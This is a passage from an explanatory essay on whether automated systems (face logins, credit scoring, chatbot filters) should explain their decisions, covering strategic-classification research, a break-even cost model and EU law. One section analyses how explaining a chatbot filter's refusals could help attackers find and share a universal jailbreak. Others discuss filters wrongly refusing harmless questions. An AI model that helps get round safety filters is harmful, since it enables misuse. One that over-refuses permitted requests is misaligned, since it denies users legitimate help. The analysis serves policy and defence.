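Now suppose the school keeps the minimum of 70 but doesn't announce it. Families ask around and conclude that it is 69. A family with 55 books buys 14 more to reach 69, and the school refuses it. The school also refuses every other deserving family with fewer than 70, even though the families' guess was off by only one book.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity:

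price of opacity = error rate when people guess the rule − error rate when they know it

If the price is above zero, the decision-maker would do better to publish. Ghalme and colleagues prove that this must be so if secrecy changes the verdict for enough people. Let E be the share of people whose verdict changes and e the error rate when everyone knows the rule. Everyone in E gets accepted under the published rule and refused under the secret one. For some of them, refusal is the right verdict, but they can't make up more than e of the population, because the published rule was wrong about each of them. The rest of E are new mistakes. The price is therefore at least

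(E − e) − e = E − 2e

If the published rule misclassifies 5 per cent of people and secrecy changes the verdict for 20 per cent, secrecy raises the error rate by at least 10 percentage points.

Ghalme and colleagues also simulated the effect using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. Applicants tried to infer the rule from other people's results. Secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few results, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had few results to learn from, the lender refused roughly half of the creditworthy ones who would have got a loan under a published rule.

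The simulation also used real social connections between Prosper's users. One woman would have got her loan by applying honestly, but nearly everyone she knew had been refused. She drew the wrong conclusion from their refusals, changed her application and was refused too. Secrecy therefore did the most harm to people whose acquaintances couldn't tell them much.

These results depend on the lender being what Ghalme and colleagues call "optimistic", meaning that it raises its standard as if everybody knew the rule but keeps the rule secret. A lender that could predict applicants' guesses could allow for them and avoid the problem. Secrecy can also reduce the lender's mistakes, because it sometimes stops people who should be refused from getting through. The calculation counts every mistake equally, so letting in one thief counts the same as turning away one good customer. A bank would have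 to weigh these mistakes differently before using the result.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, reach a similar conclusion about hiring with a different model. Some features of applicants make them better at the job, while others are only correlated with being good at it. If the employer publishes its rule, applicants can imitate the second kind, which makes it less useful for telling them apart. But they also have a reason to invest in the features that improve their work, such as training. The employer can gain overall, while the applicants may be worse off because they have to make the extra effort.

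Yan Huang, one of the researchers, believes the results extend to other situations in which a firm wants to learn something private about people, according to a Carnegie Mellon University summary. The study left out privacy and competition, according to the same summary. But the model fits a face login poorly, because an impostor can't become the customer in the way that a job applicant can become a better worker, so publishing the rule gives the impostor nothing useful to invest in.

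### Gaming and real improvement

*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) defines gaming as changing your behaviour to affect a system's estimate without changing the quality the system is meant to measure. If a health insurer scores people by their food purchases and fitness trackers, someone who buys carrots he doesn't eat and straps the tracker to his dog is gaming the score, but someone who starts to exercise is not, because he is improving his health.

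In these models, "gaming" is a neutral term that covers some honest users. A customer who takes off her sunglasses at a face login changes the input only to get a different verdict, as does a student who rewords a harmless question. Neither has changed the facts being judged, which are who the customer is and what the student wants to know, but the new verdict is the correct one. For these systems, it is more useful to ask whether an explanation makes the verdicts more accurate than whether people are gaming.

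When a customer's health really improves, both the customer and the insurer can benefit. Gaming mostly benefits people with the time, money or knowledge to do it, and Bambauer and Zarsky expect these people will usually be wealthy and educated. Among criminals, gaming favours large organisations. If police use a fixed set of signs to decide which cars to search, a smuggling network has the resources to work out the signs and avoid them. The searches then fall more heavily on petty criminals and innocent drivers.

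Operators can respond by making the system more complex, adding randomness or changing it often, but these measures also harm some people. Frequent changes deter people who casually game the system but reward the most determined, who keep working out the new rules. They would also make earlier explanations useless to honest users. Operators can also rely on things that people can't easily change, such as where they live, but this can penalise people in poor neighbourhoods.

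Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that people can game decision-making algorithms in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. This is plausible for a credit score based on years of repayments, which an applicant can't change. It is less plausible for a chatbot filter, because the user writes every word of the request being screened.

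### A break-even calculation

A company can compare the benefits and harms of disclosure by putting a value on each. This example uses invented numbers to show how the calculation works.

Suppose a system wrongly blocks 10,000 honest users. Explanations enable an extra 30 per cent of them to fix the problem, which is worth $5 to each:

10,000 × 0.30 × $5 = $15,000

There are also 50 attackers, and explanations raise each one's chance of success by 5 percentage points:

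50 × 0.05 = 2.5 extra successes

Explaining pays only if each extra success costs less than $6,000 on average ($15,000 divided by 2.5). In the table, only the loss changes.

| System | Invented loss per extra success | Total extra loss | Result of explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | $1 | $2.50 | Gain of $14,997.50 |
| Bank login, small accounts | $2,000 | $5,000 | Gain of $10,000 |
| Bank login, large accounts | $20,000 | $50,000 | Loss of $35,000 |
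| Chatbot filter for weapons advice | $100,000 | $250,000 | Loss of $235,000 |

Limiting how much a customer can transfer after a face login would reduce what a thief can take, which could make disclosure worthwhile for the bank. Disclosure appears safe for the spam filter only because the example assumes few messages per spammer, and spammers work in bulk. If each of the 50 spammers sent 100,000 messages, the same 5 points would let through an extra 250,000, and the break-even loss would fall to 6 cents per message.

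The figure for weapons advice is based on one successful request in 100,000 leading to an attack that does $10 billion of damage. If the true chance were one in 10 million, the average loss per successful request would be $1,000, and explaining would be the better choice by this calculation. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of 100, so the result depends on a guess and can't establish whether to explain decisions about weapons advice.

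The other inputs are uncertain too. In the experiment on face logins, the largest gain from an explanation tool was 40 percentage points, which would cut the break-even loss from $6,000 to $750, but most of the gains were small or absent. If explanations helped 3 per cent more honest users instead of 30, the break-even loss would fall from $6,000 to $600.

As Byrden's objection suggests, a company can also explain part of a decision. Suppose a short message such as "too dark" helps 20 per cent more honest users and raises attackers' success rate by only 1 percentage point. The message then brings in $10,000 and allows half an extra successful attack on average, so it is worthwhile as long as each successful attack costs the company less than $20,000. Giving the full explanation instead brings in another $5,000 but allows two more successful attacks, so the added detail is worthwhile only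 if each attack costs less than $2,500. A bank that loses $5,000 per break-in should therefore choose the short message, even though the full explanation would also be better than silence.

### When one success can be reused

The average counts 2.5 extra successes as 2.5 separate losses. This is roughly right for thieves who each empty one account. It can be badly wrong for a chatbot filter, where an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can post it online for thousands of others to use. The harm then depends on whether anyone finds a jailbreak, and hardly at all on how many attackers find it for themselves.

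If the 50 attackers work independently and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

Suppose each of 50 attackers has a 10 per cent chance of success without explanations and 15 per cent with them. The chance that at least one succeeds rises from 99.5 to 99.97 per cent, so explanations barely affect whether the jailbreak gets out, though it may get out sooner. But if explanations raise each attacker's chance from 0.1 to 5.1 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 5 to 93 per cent. In both cases, explanations add an average of 2.5 successes.

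If a single successful jailbreak is enough to do the damage, explaining a filter's decisions can do more harm when the filter is strong than when it is weak. The amount of harm also depends on how quickly the company notices the jailbreak and blocks it. Companies can retrain a filter once they know about a method, but they can't take back a recipe that someone has already copied.

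## Legal rights to an explanation and their security limits

A company can't always decide for itself whether explaining a decision is worth the security risk, because some laws require it to give reasons. The European Union has three such laws, on personal data, AI and online services. They cover different decisions and give companies different grounds for withholding information.

### What the GDPR requires

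Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such decisions only in certain cases, for example with the person's explicit consent. The person can then usually contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

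Lawyers argued for years about whether that phrase meant an explanation of the person's own case or only a general description of the system. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of the argument in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good, so she had reason to suspect a mistake.

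An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the law by giving CK neither this information nor a sufficient reason for withholding it. The court that had to enforce the decision then asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice. According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how.

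The word "actually" effectively requires a faithful explanation, so a lender that relied on an approximation such as LIME would be taking a risk.

The Court also said that handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. But it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is called a counterfactual explanation, and Wachter and colleagues had proposed it in 2017 with the GDPR in mind. For example, Dun & Bradstreet might tell a customer that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill, which would reveal a mistake if she has no unpaid bills.

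Telling credit applicants what would have changed the decision is a sensible compromise, because they still can't easily fake years of paid bills.

### Trade secrets and security

Dun & Bradstreet argued that an explanation would reveal its trade secrets. The CJEU held that a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as an in camera procedure, in which the judge examines the material in private. A national law can't set a general rule that denies access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

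The Court was weighing business secrets and other people's data, not the risk that an explanation would help someone evade the system. A bank that wanted to hide how it detects masks could argue that its method is a trade secret. It might also rely on a national law made under Article 23 of the GDPR, which lets governments restrict these rights to prevent crime, among other purposes. But the ruling suggests that the bank's claim wouldn't be enough, and that someone independent would have to examine the information it withheld.

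The procedure for using the right also makes it a poor tool for attackers. A company normally has a month to answer a request. It can ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking, and it can refuse requests that are clearly excessive. If each answer took a month, an attacker who adjusted a picture after each explanation would need more than four years for 50 rounds, and he would have to pass as the customer in his letters too.

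The delay matters much less to somebody who has been refused credit than to a customer trying to pay a bill with a face login, for whom an explanation next month is nearly useless.

A user whose face login fails may not be entitled to an explanation. The login decides without human involvement, and the GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify people. But if she can type a password instead, the failure affects her less than a refusal of credit would. Someone whose face check fails every time she claims unemployment benefit, with no other way to apply, would have a much stronger case.

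A company can also owe an explanation when another company makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can count as the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Dun & Bradstreet was in a similar position, since it supplied the assessment and the phone company rejected CK.

### Which decisions the AI Act covers

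Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. According to *Article 86*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the right applies when an organisation makes a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

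The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act can cover decisions that a human makes using the AI's output, which Article 22 of the GDPR often doesn't. But it applies only if no other EU law already provides that right, so someone in CK's position would use the GDPR. An academic article from AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect for this reason, and because it covers only high-risk systems.

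The right to an explanation covers the AI systems listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes AI used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The credit scoring entry excludes AI used to detect financial fraud, one of the uses where an explanation would help a criminal most.

The list also includes remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face from a security camera with a database. It excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, as the extract in Statewatch's *Annex I* shows. *Recital 54*, part of the Act's introductory text, says the exclusion covers checks for access to a service, a device or a building. The AI Act Service Desk gives unlocking a phone and logging in to a bank account as examples of confirming identity.

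A suspect whom a system picks out from security footage might therefore have a right to an explanation under Article 86, unless another law restricts it, while a customer locked out of her bank account by a failed login would not. The reason given in Recital 17 for the same exclusion elsewhere in the Act is that confirming someone's identity is likely to have only a minor effect on their rights compared with remote identification, so the difference doesn't seem to be about security. That reason fits most failed logins, but losing access to a bank account is more than a minor effect.

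BEUC, a European federation of consumer organisations, wants a broad reading of the right. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation should tell people enough to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it. BEUC also wants organisations to send explanations without waiting for a request, which would remove the delay and the identity check that make the GDPR right awkward for an attacker to use. This matters little for job applications, because few people can apply for the same job many times.

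### When Article 86 starts to apply

Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. A few days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the timetable. The main duties for high-risk systems on the Annex III list now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws start on 2 August 2028. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the privacy think tank FPF, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and the need for more guidance.

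It isn't clear whether the delay affects the right to an explanation. The Omnibus postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but the right is in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so people may have had it since August 2026. However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. If no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, the right can't apply to anything until then.

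Another amendment supports the later date. It applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules start only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Read literally, this would let a private lender keep using an unchanged credit model from 2026 without ever having to give an explanation under Article 86. Its customers would still have their rights under the GDPR.

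### Reasons for removing a post

Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, applies to online services that store what users post, such as social networks. These services must give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content because it is illegal or breaks their terms, or when they stop payments, suspend the service or close an account on those grounds. The statement is due by the time the restriction starts, as long as the company has the user's electronic contact details.

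The statement must include the facts the company relied on, whether it used automated means, which law or term the content broke and how to challenge the decision. It must be as precise as reasonably possible in the circumstances. The article requires more than a category label, but it does not require a score or a list of the words that triggered a filter.

Unlike the GDPR and the AI Act, the DSA doesn't require a company to give reasons when it restricts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The DSA's introductory text links such content to deliberate manipulation of a service, for example through bots or fake accounts. Without this exception, a spammer with 10,000 fake accounts would receive 10,000 statements of reasons and could use them to improve the next batch.

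The exception covers only deceptive commercial content posted in bulk. A company can't use it to avoid explaining decisions about hate speech or weapon recipes, even though the people who post them also try to evade filters. Lawmakers seem to have accepted the risk of helping them when a post is more likely to be a person's own speech.

But the exception depends on the same decision that a user may want to dispute. Suppose a market trader posts the same honest advertisement in 200 local groups and a filter mistakes it for a scam. If the company relies on the filter's decision to apply the exception, the trader gets no statement of reasons and may not realise what the mistake was. Withholding explanations from spammers is no injustice, but a wrongly accused trader needs an explanation more than most users do.

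### Whether a chatbot must explain a refusal

None of the three laws clearly requires a company to explain an ordinary chatbot refusal. The table applies each law to five examples. The GDPR answer in the first row follows from the Court's ruling, while the other answers are interpretations of the laws' text.

| Decision | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | DSA, Article 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automated credit check stops someone getting a phone contract | Yes | Not needed, because the GDPR applies | No |
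| A face login fails, but a password works | Probably not | No | No |
| A chatbot refuses a harmless question | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| A chatbot company closes an account because of what the user wrote | Possibly | No | Possibly |
| A social network removes a post | Possibly | No | Yes, unless it is deceptive bulk advertising |

The main obstacle to claiming an explanation under the GDPR is showing that the decision had a large enough effect on the user. A chemistry student whose question a chatbot refuses can rephrase it, try another chatbot or open a textbook. A security engineer who loses access to a tool she needs for her job has a stronger case, but she would still have to show that a computer made the decision without human involvement.

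Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't apply to general conversation with a chatbot because that use isn't on the high-risk list. The AI Act Service Desk discusses a content moderation tool that scans text and pictures, but only to explain that it doesn't categorise people by biometric data. If an employer used a chatbot to choose between job applicants, Article 86 could cover a rejected applicant, but it wouldn't cover the employer if the chatbot refused to answer a question.

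The DSA is the hardest of the three to apply. When a chatbot refuses a request, it declines to write something new, and the company usually doesn't remove or hide anything the user posted. Closing an account because of the user's messages, or removing a custom chatbot the user has published, looks more like the restrictions in Article 17. Even then, the article would apply only if the company counts as one that stores information at the user's request.

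Lawmakers expect some AI systems to fall under the DSA. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council refer to AI systems that qualify as a very large online platform or search engine. Article 17 covers platforms and other services that store users' content, so a chatbot classed only as a search engine would have extra duties under the DSA but would not automatically have to give reasons for each refusal.

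For now, the notices that chatbot users get are mostly voluntary, except where a company's own terms promise them. A company that wants to protect its filter probably doesn't need a legal exception to hide the reason for a refusal.

### Official advice on limiting detail

The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and its regulator, the ICO, has given more practical advice on gaming than the EU laws do. The ICO wrote *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The guidance advises organisations to withhold more information where AI detects wrongdoing. It separates six kinds of explanation: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible, what data the organisation used, and what it did about fairness, safety and the effects on people.

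This makes it easier to withhold one detail and disclose the rest. A bank could keep its match scores secret and still tell a customer which photo it compared hers with, when it took that photo, who can review the failed match and how often the system rejects genuine customers. An impostor couldn't learn from this how to alter a picture, though the date of the photo might help him choose one. The customer may find the date more useful than the score, for example if the photo is ten years old.

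In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, doubts that technical explanations are secure and reliable enough for some legal uses, such as assessing AI products and protecting consumers. It accepts that explanation methods help researchers make discoveries and companies improve their models. The agency wrote the paper partly for the experts working out how to apply the AI Act, some of whom might otherwise treat a heatmap as proof that a system works properly.

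### Explanations chosen to suit the company

The BSI's doubts apply to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method calculates after the model has made its decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the law relies on such explanations where they work worst, which is when the parties have opposing interests. They are useful when everyone wants the same thing, such as when a company and a group of doctors are improving a tool that detects skin cancer. But when a customer suspects a bank of discrimination, the bank knows that she may use the explanation against it, so it has no incentive to reveal how its model really works.

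The bank doesn't need to lie. Suppose a lender adds up points for income and postcode and requires 60. An applicant has 25 for income and 15 for postcode, a total of 40. The lender explains the refusal by comparing her with people it accepted:

| Comparison | Income points | Postcode points | What the difference suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 25 | 15 | |
| Average accepted applicant | 40 | 25 | Income matters more: 15 points against 10 |
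| Average accepted applicant with the same income | 25 | 38 | Only the postcode matters: 23 points against 0 |

The figures are invented, but both comparisons would be true. A lender worried about a discrimination claim would choose the first and tell her the main reason was her income. Counterfactual explanations give the lender a similar choice, because 20 more points for either income or postcode would have got her the loan.

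Bordt and colleagues argue that a company can make these choices in ways nobody outside can detect, and that real models leave far more room for such choices because they often use dozens or hundreds of features. The Court's ruling in CK's case limits these choices a little. Because a person must be able to understand which of her data went into the decision, the lender would have to make clear that it used the postcode, but it could still choose what to emphasise.

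Security teams favour vague reasons because they worry about dishonest customers, while Bordt and colleagues worry about dishonest companies. Both concerns may be justified at a face login. The message "Face not recognised" gives an impostor little help, but it also hides the problem if the bank's system rejects dark-skinned customers more often than others. An outsider who sees only the message can't tell whether the bank meant to stop impostors or to hide that problem.

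More detail wouldn't necessarily solve this. A bank that can choose its explanation can mislead customers with a long one as easily as a short one, and the long one may also help an attacker. Customers are better off with reasons they can check. For example, a customer who is told her image was too dark can check the lighting, but she can't check a heatmap that attributes the decision to her eyebrows.

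Bordt and colleagues focus on tables of personal details, such as age and income, and don't establish how much freedom companies have when they explain decisions about faces or text. They wrote about a draft of the AI Act that, in their view, contained no general duty to explain. The final Act requires explanations for some decisions, so their objection has become more relevant.

### Explaining to an authority or auditor

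A company can give a user a short reason and give the full explanation to someone who has no interest in evading the system. The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets already works like this. For some AI systems, including chatbots run by the company that developed the underlying model, the Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office order the company to provide access to the system and explain it. The office can appoint independent experts and auditors to help.

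This partly answers the objection about self-serving explanations. The European Parliament and Council provided for fines on companies that give the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company that refuses to answer fully during an inspection can also face a penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day it continues to refuse. A customer who suspects that her bank has chosen a convenient explanation has no comparable way to pressure it.

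An auditor can also test a system's decisions directly instead of relying on what the company tells them. Bordt and colleagues point out that this is usually better, because an outside examiner can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision. For example, if experts judged a random sample of 400 requests that a chatbot filter had blocked and found 200 of them harmless, the estimated share of wrong blocks would be 50 per cent, plus or minus 5 percentage points. For a face login, the auditor could compare how often the system rejects genuine customers from different groups. Attackers would learn almost nothing about how to get through if either result were published.

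The auditor could also test the stated reasons. If a filter labels a request "weapons", the auditor can remove the part about weapons and see whether the verdict changes. Individual results for 400 requests would help an attacker, so the auditor would need to publish only the share of labels that passed the test. The auditor would also need to protect their files, because a leak could expose the thresholds, the scores and every weakness found.

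An audit comes too late to help a user who is blocked today. If an auditor reports in March that half of a filter's blocks were wrong, a student blocked in January has already given up on her question. A regulator also needs a rule to enforce before it can act on an audit. The AI Office can use the information it collects only to apply the AI Act, which doesn't limit how many harmless questions a chatbot may refuse. The office might find that a filter blocks far too many biologists and have no power to order a change.

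National authorities may not be ready either. When the Omnibus was published in July 2026, only a few EU countries had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for the AI Act, according to FPF.

The Court's approach to trade secrets could be adapted to security if an authority ruled on types of message instead of individual cases, since no authority could privately examine every failed face login in Europe. It could review a bank's reasons for showing only "face not recognised" once, check the rejection rates behind the message, and decide whether customers should be told more. The bank would have to justify its secrecy to an authority that could see the withheld information, but the review would be private, so an impostor would learn nothing from it.
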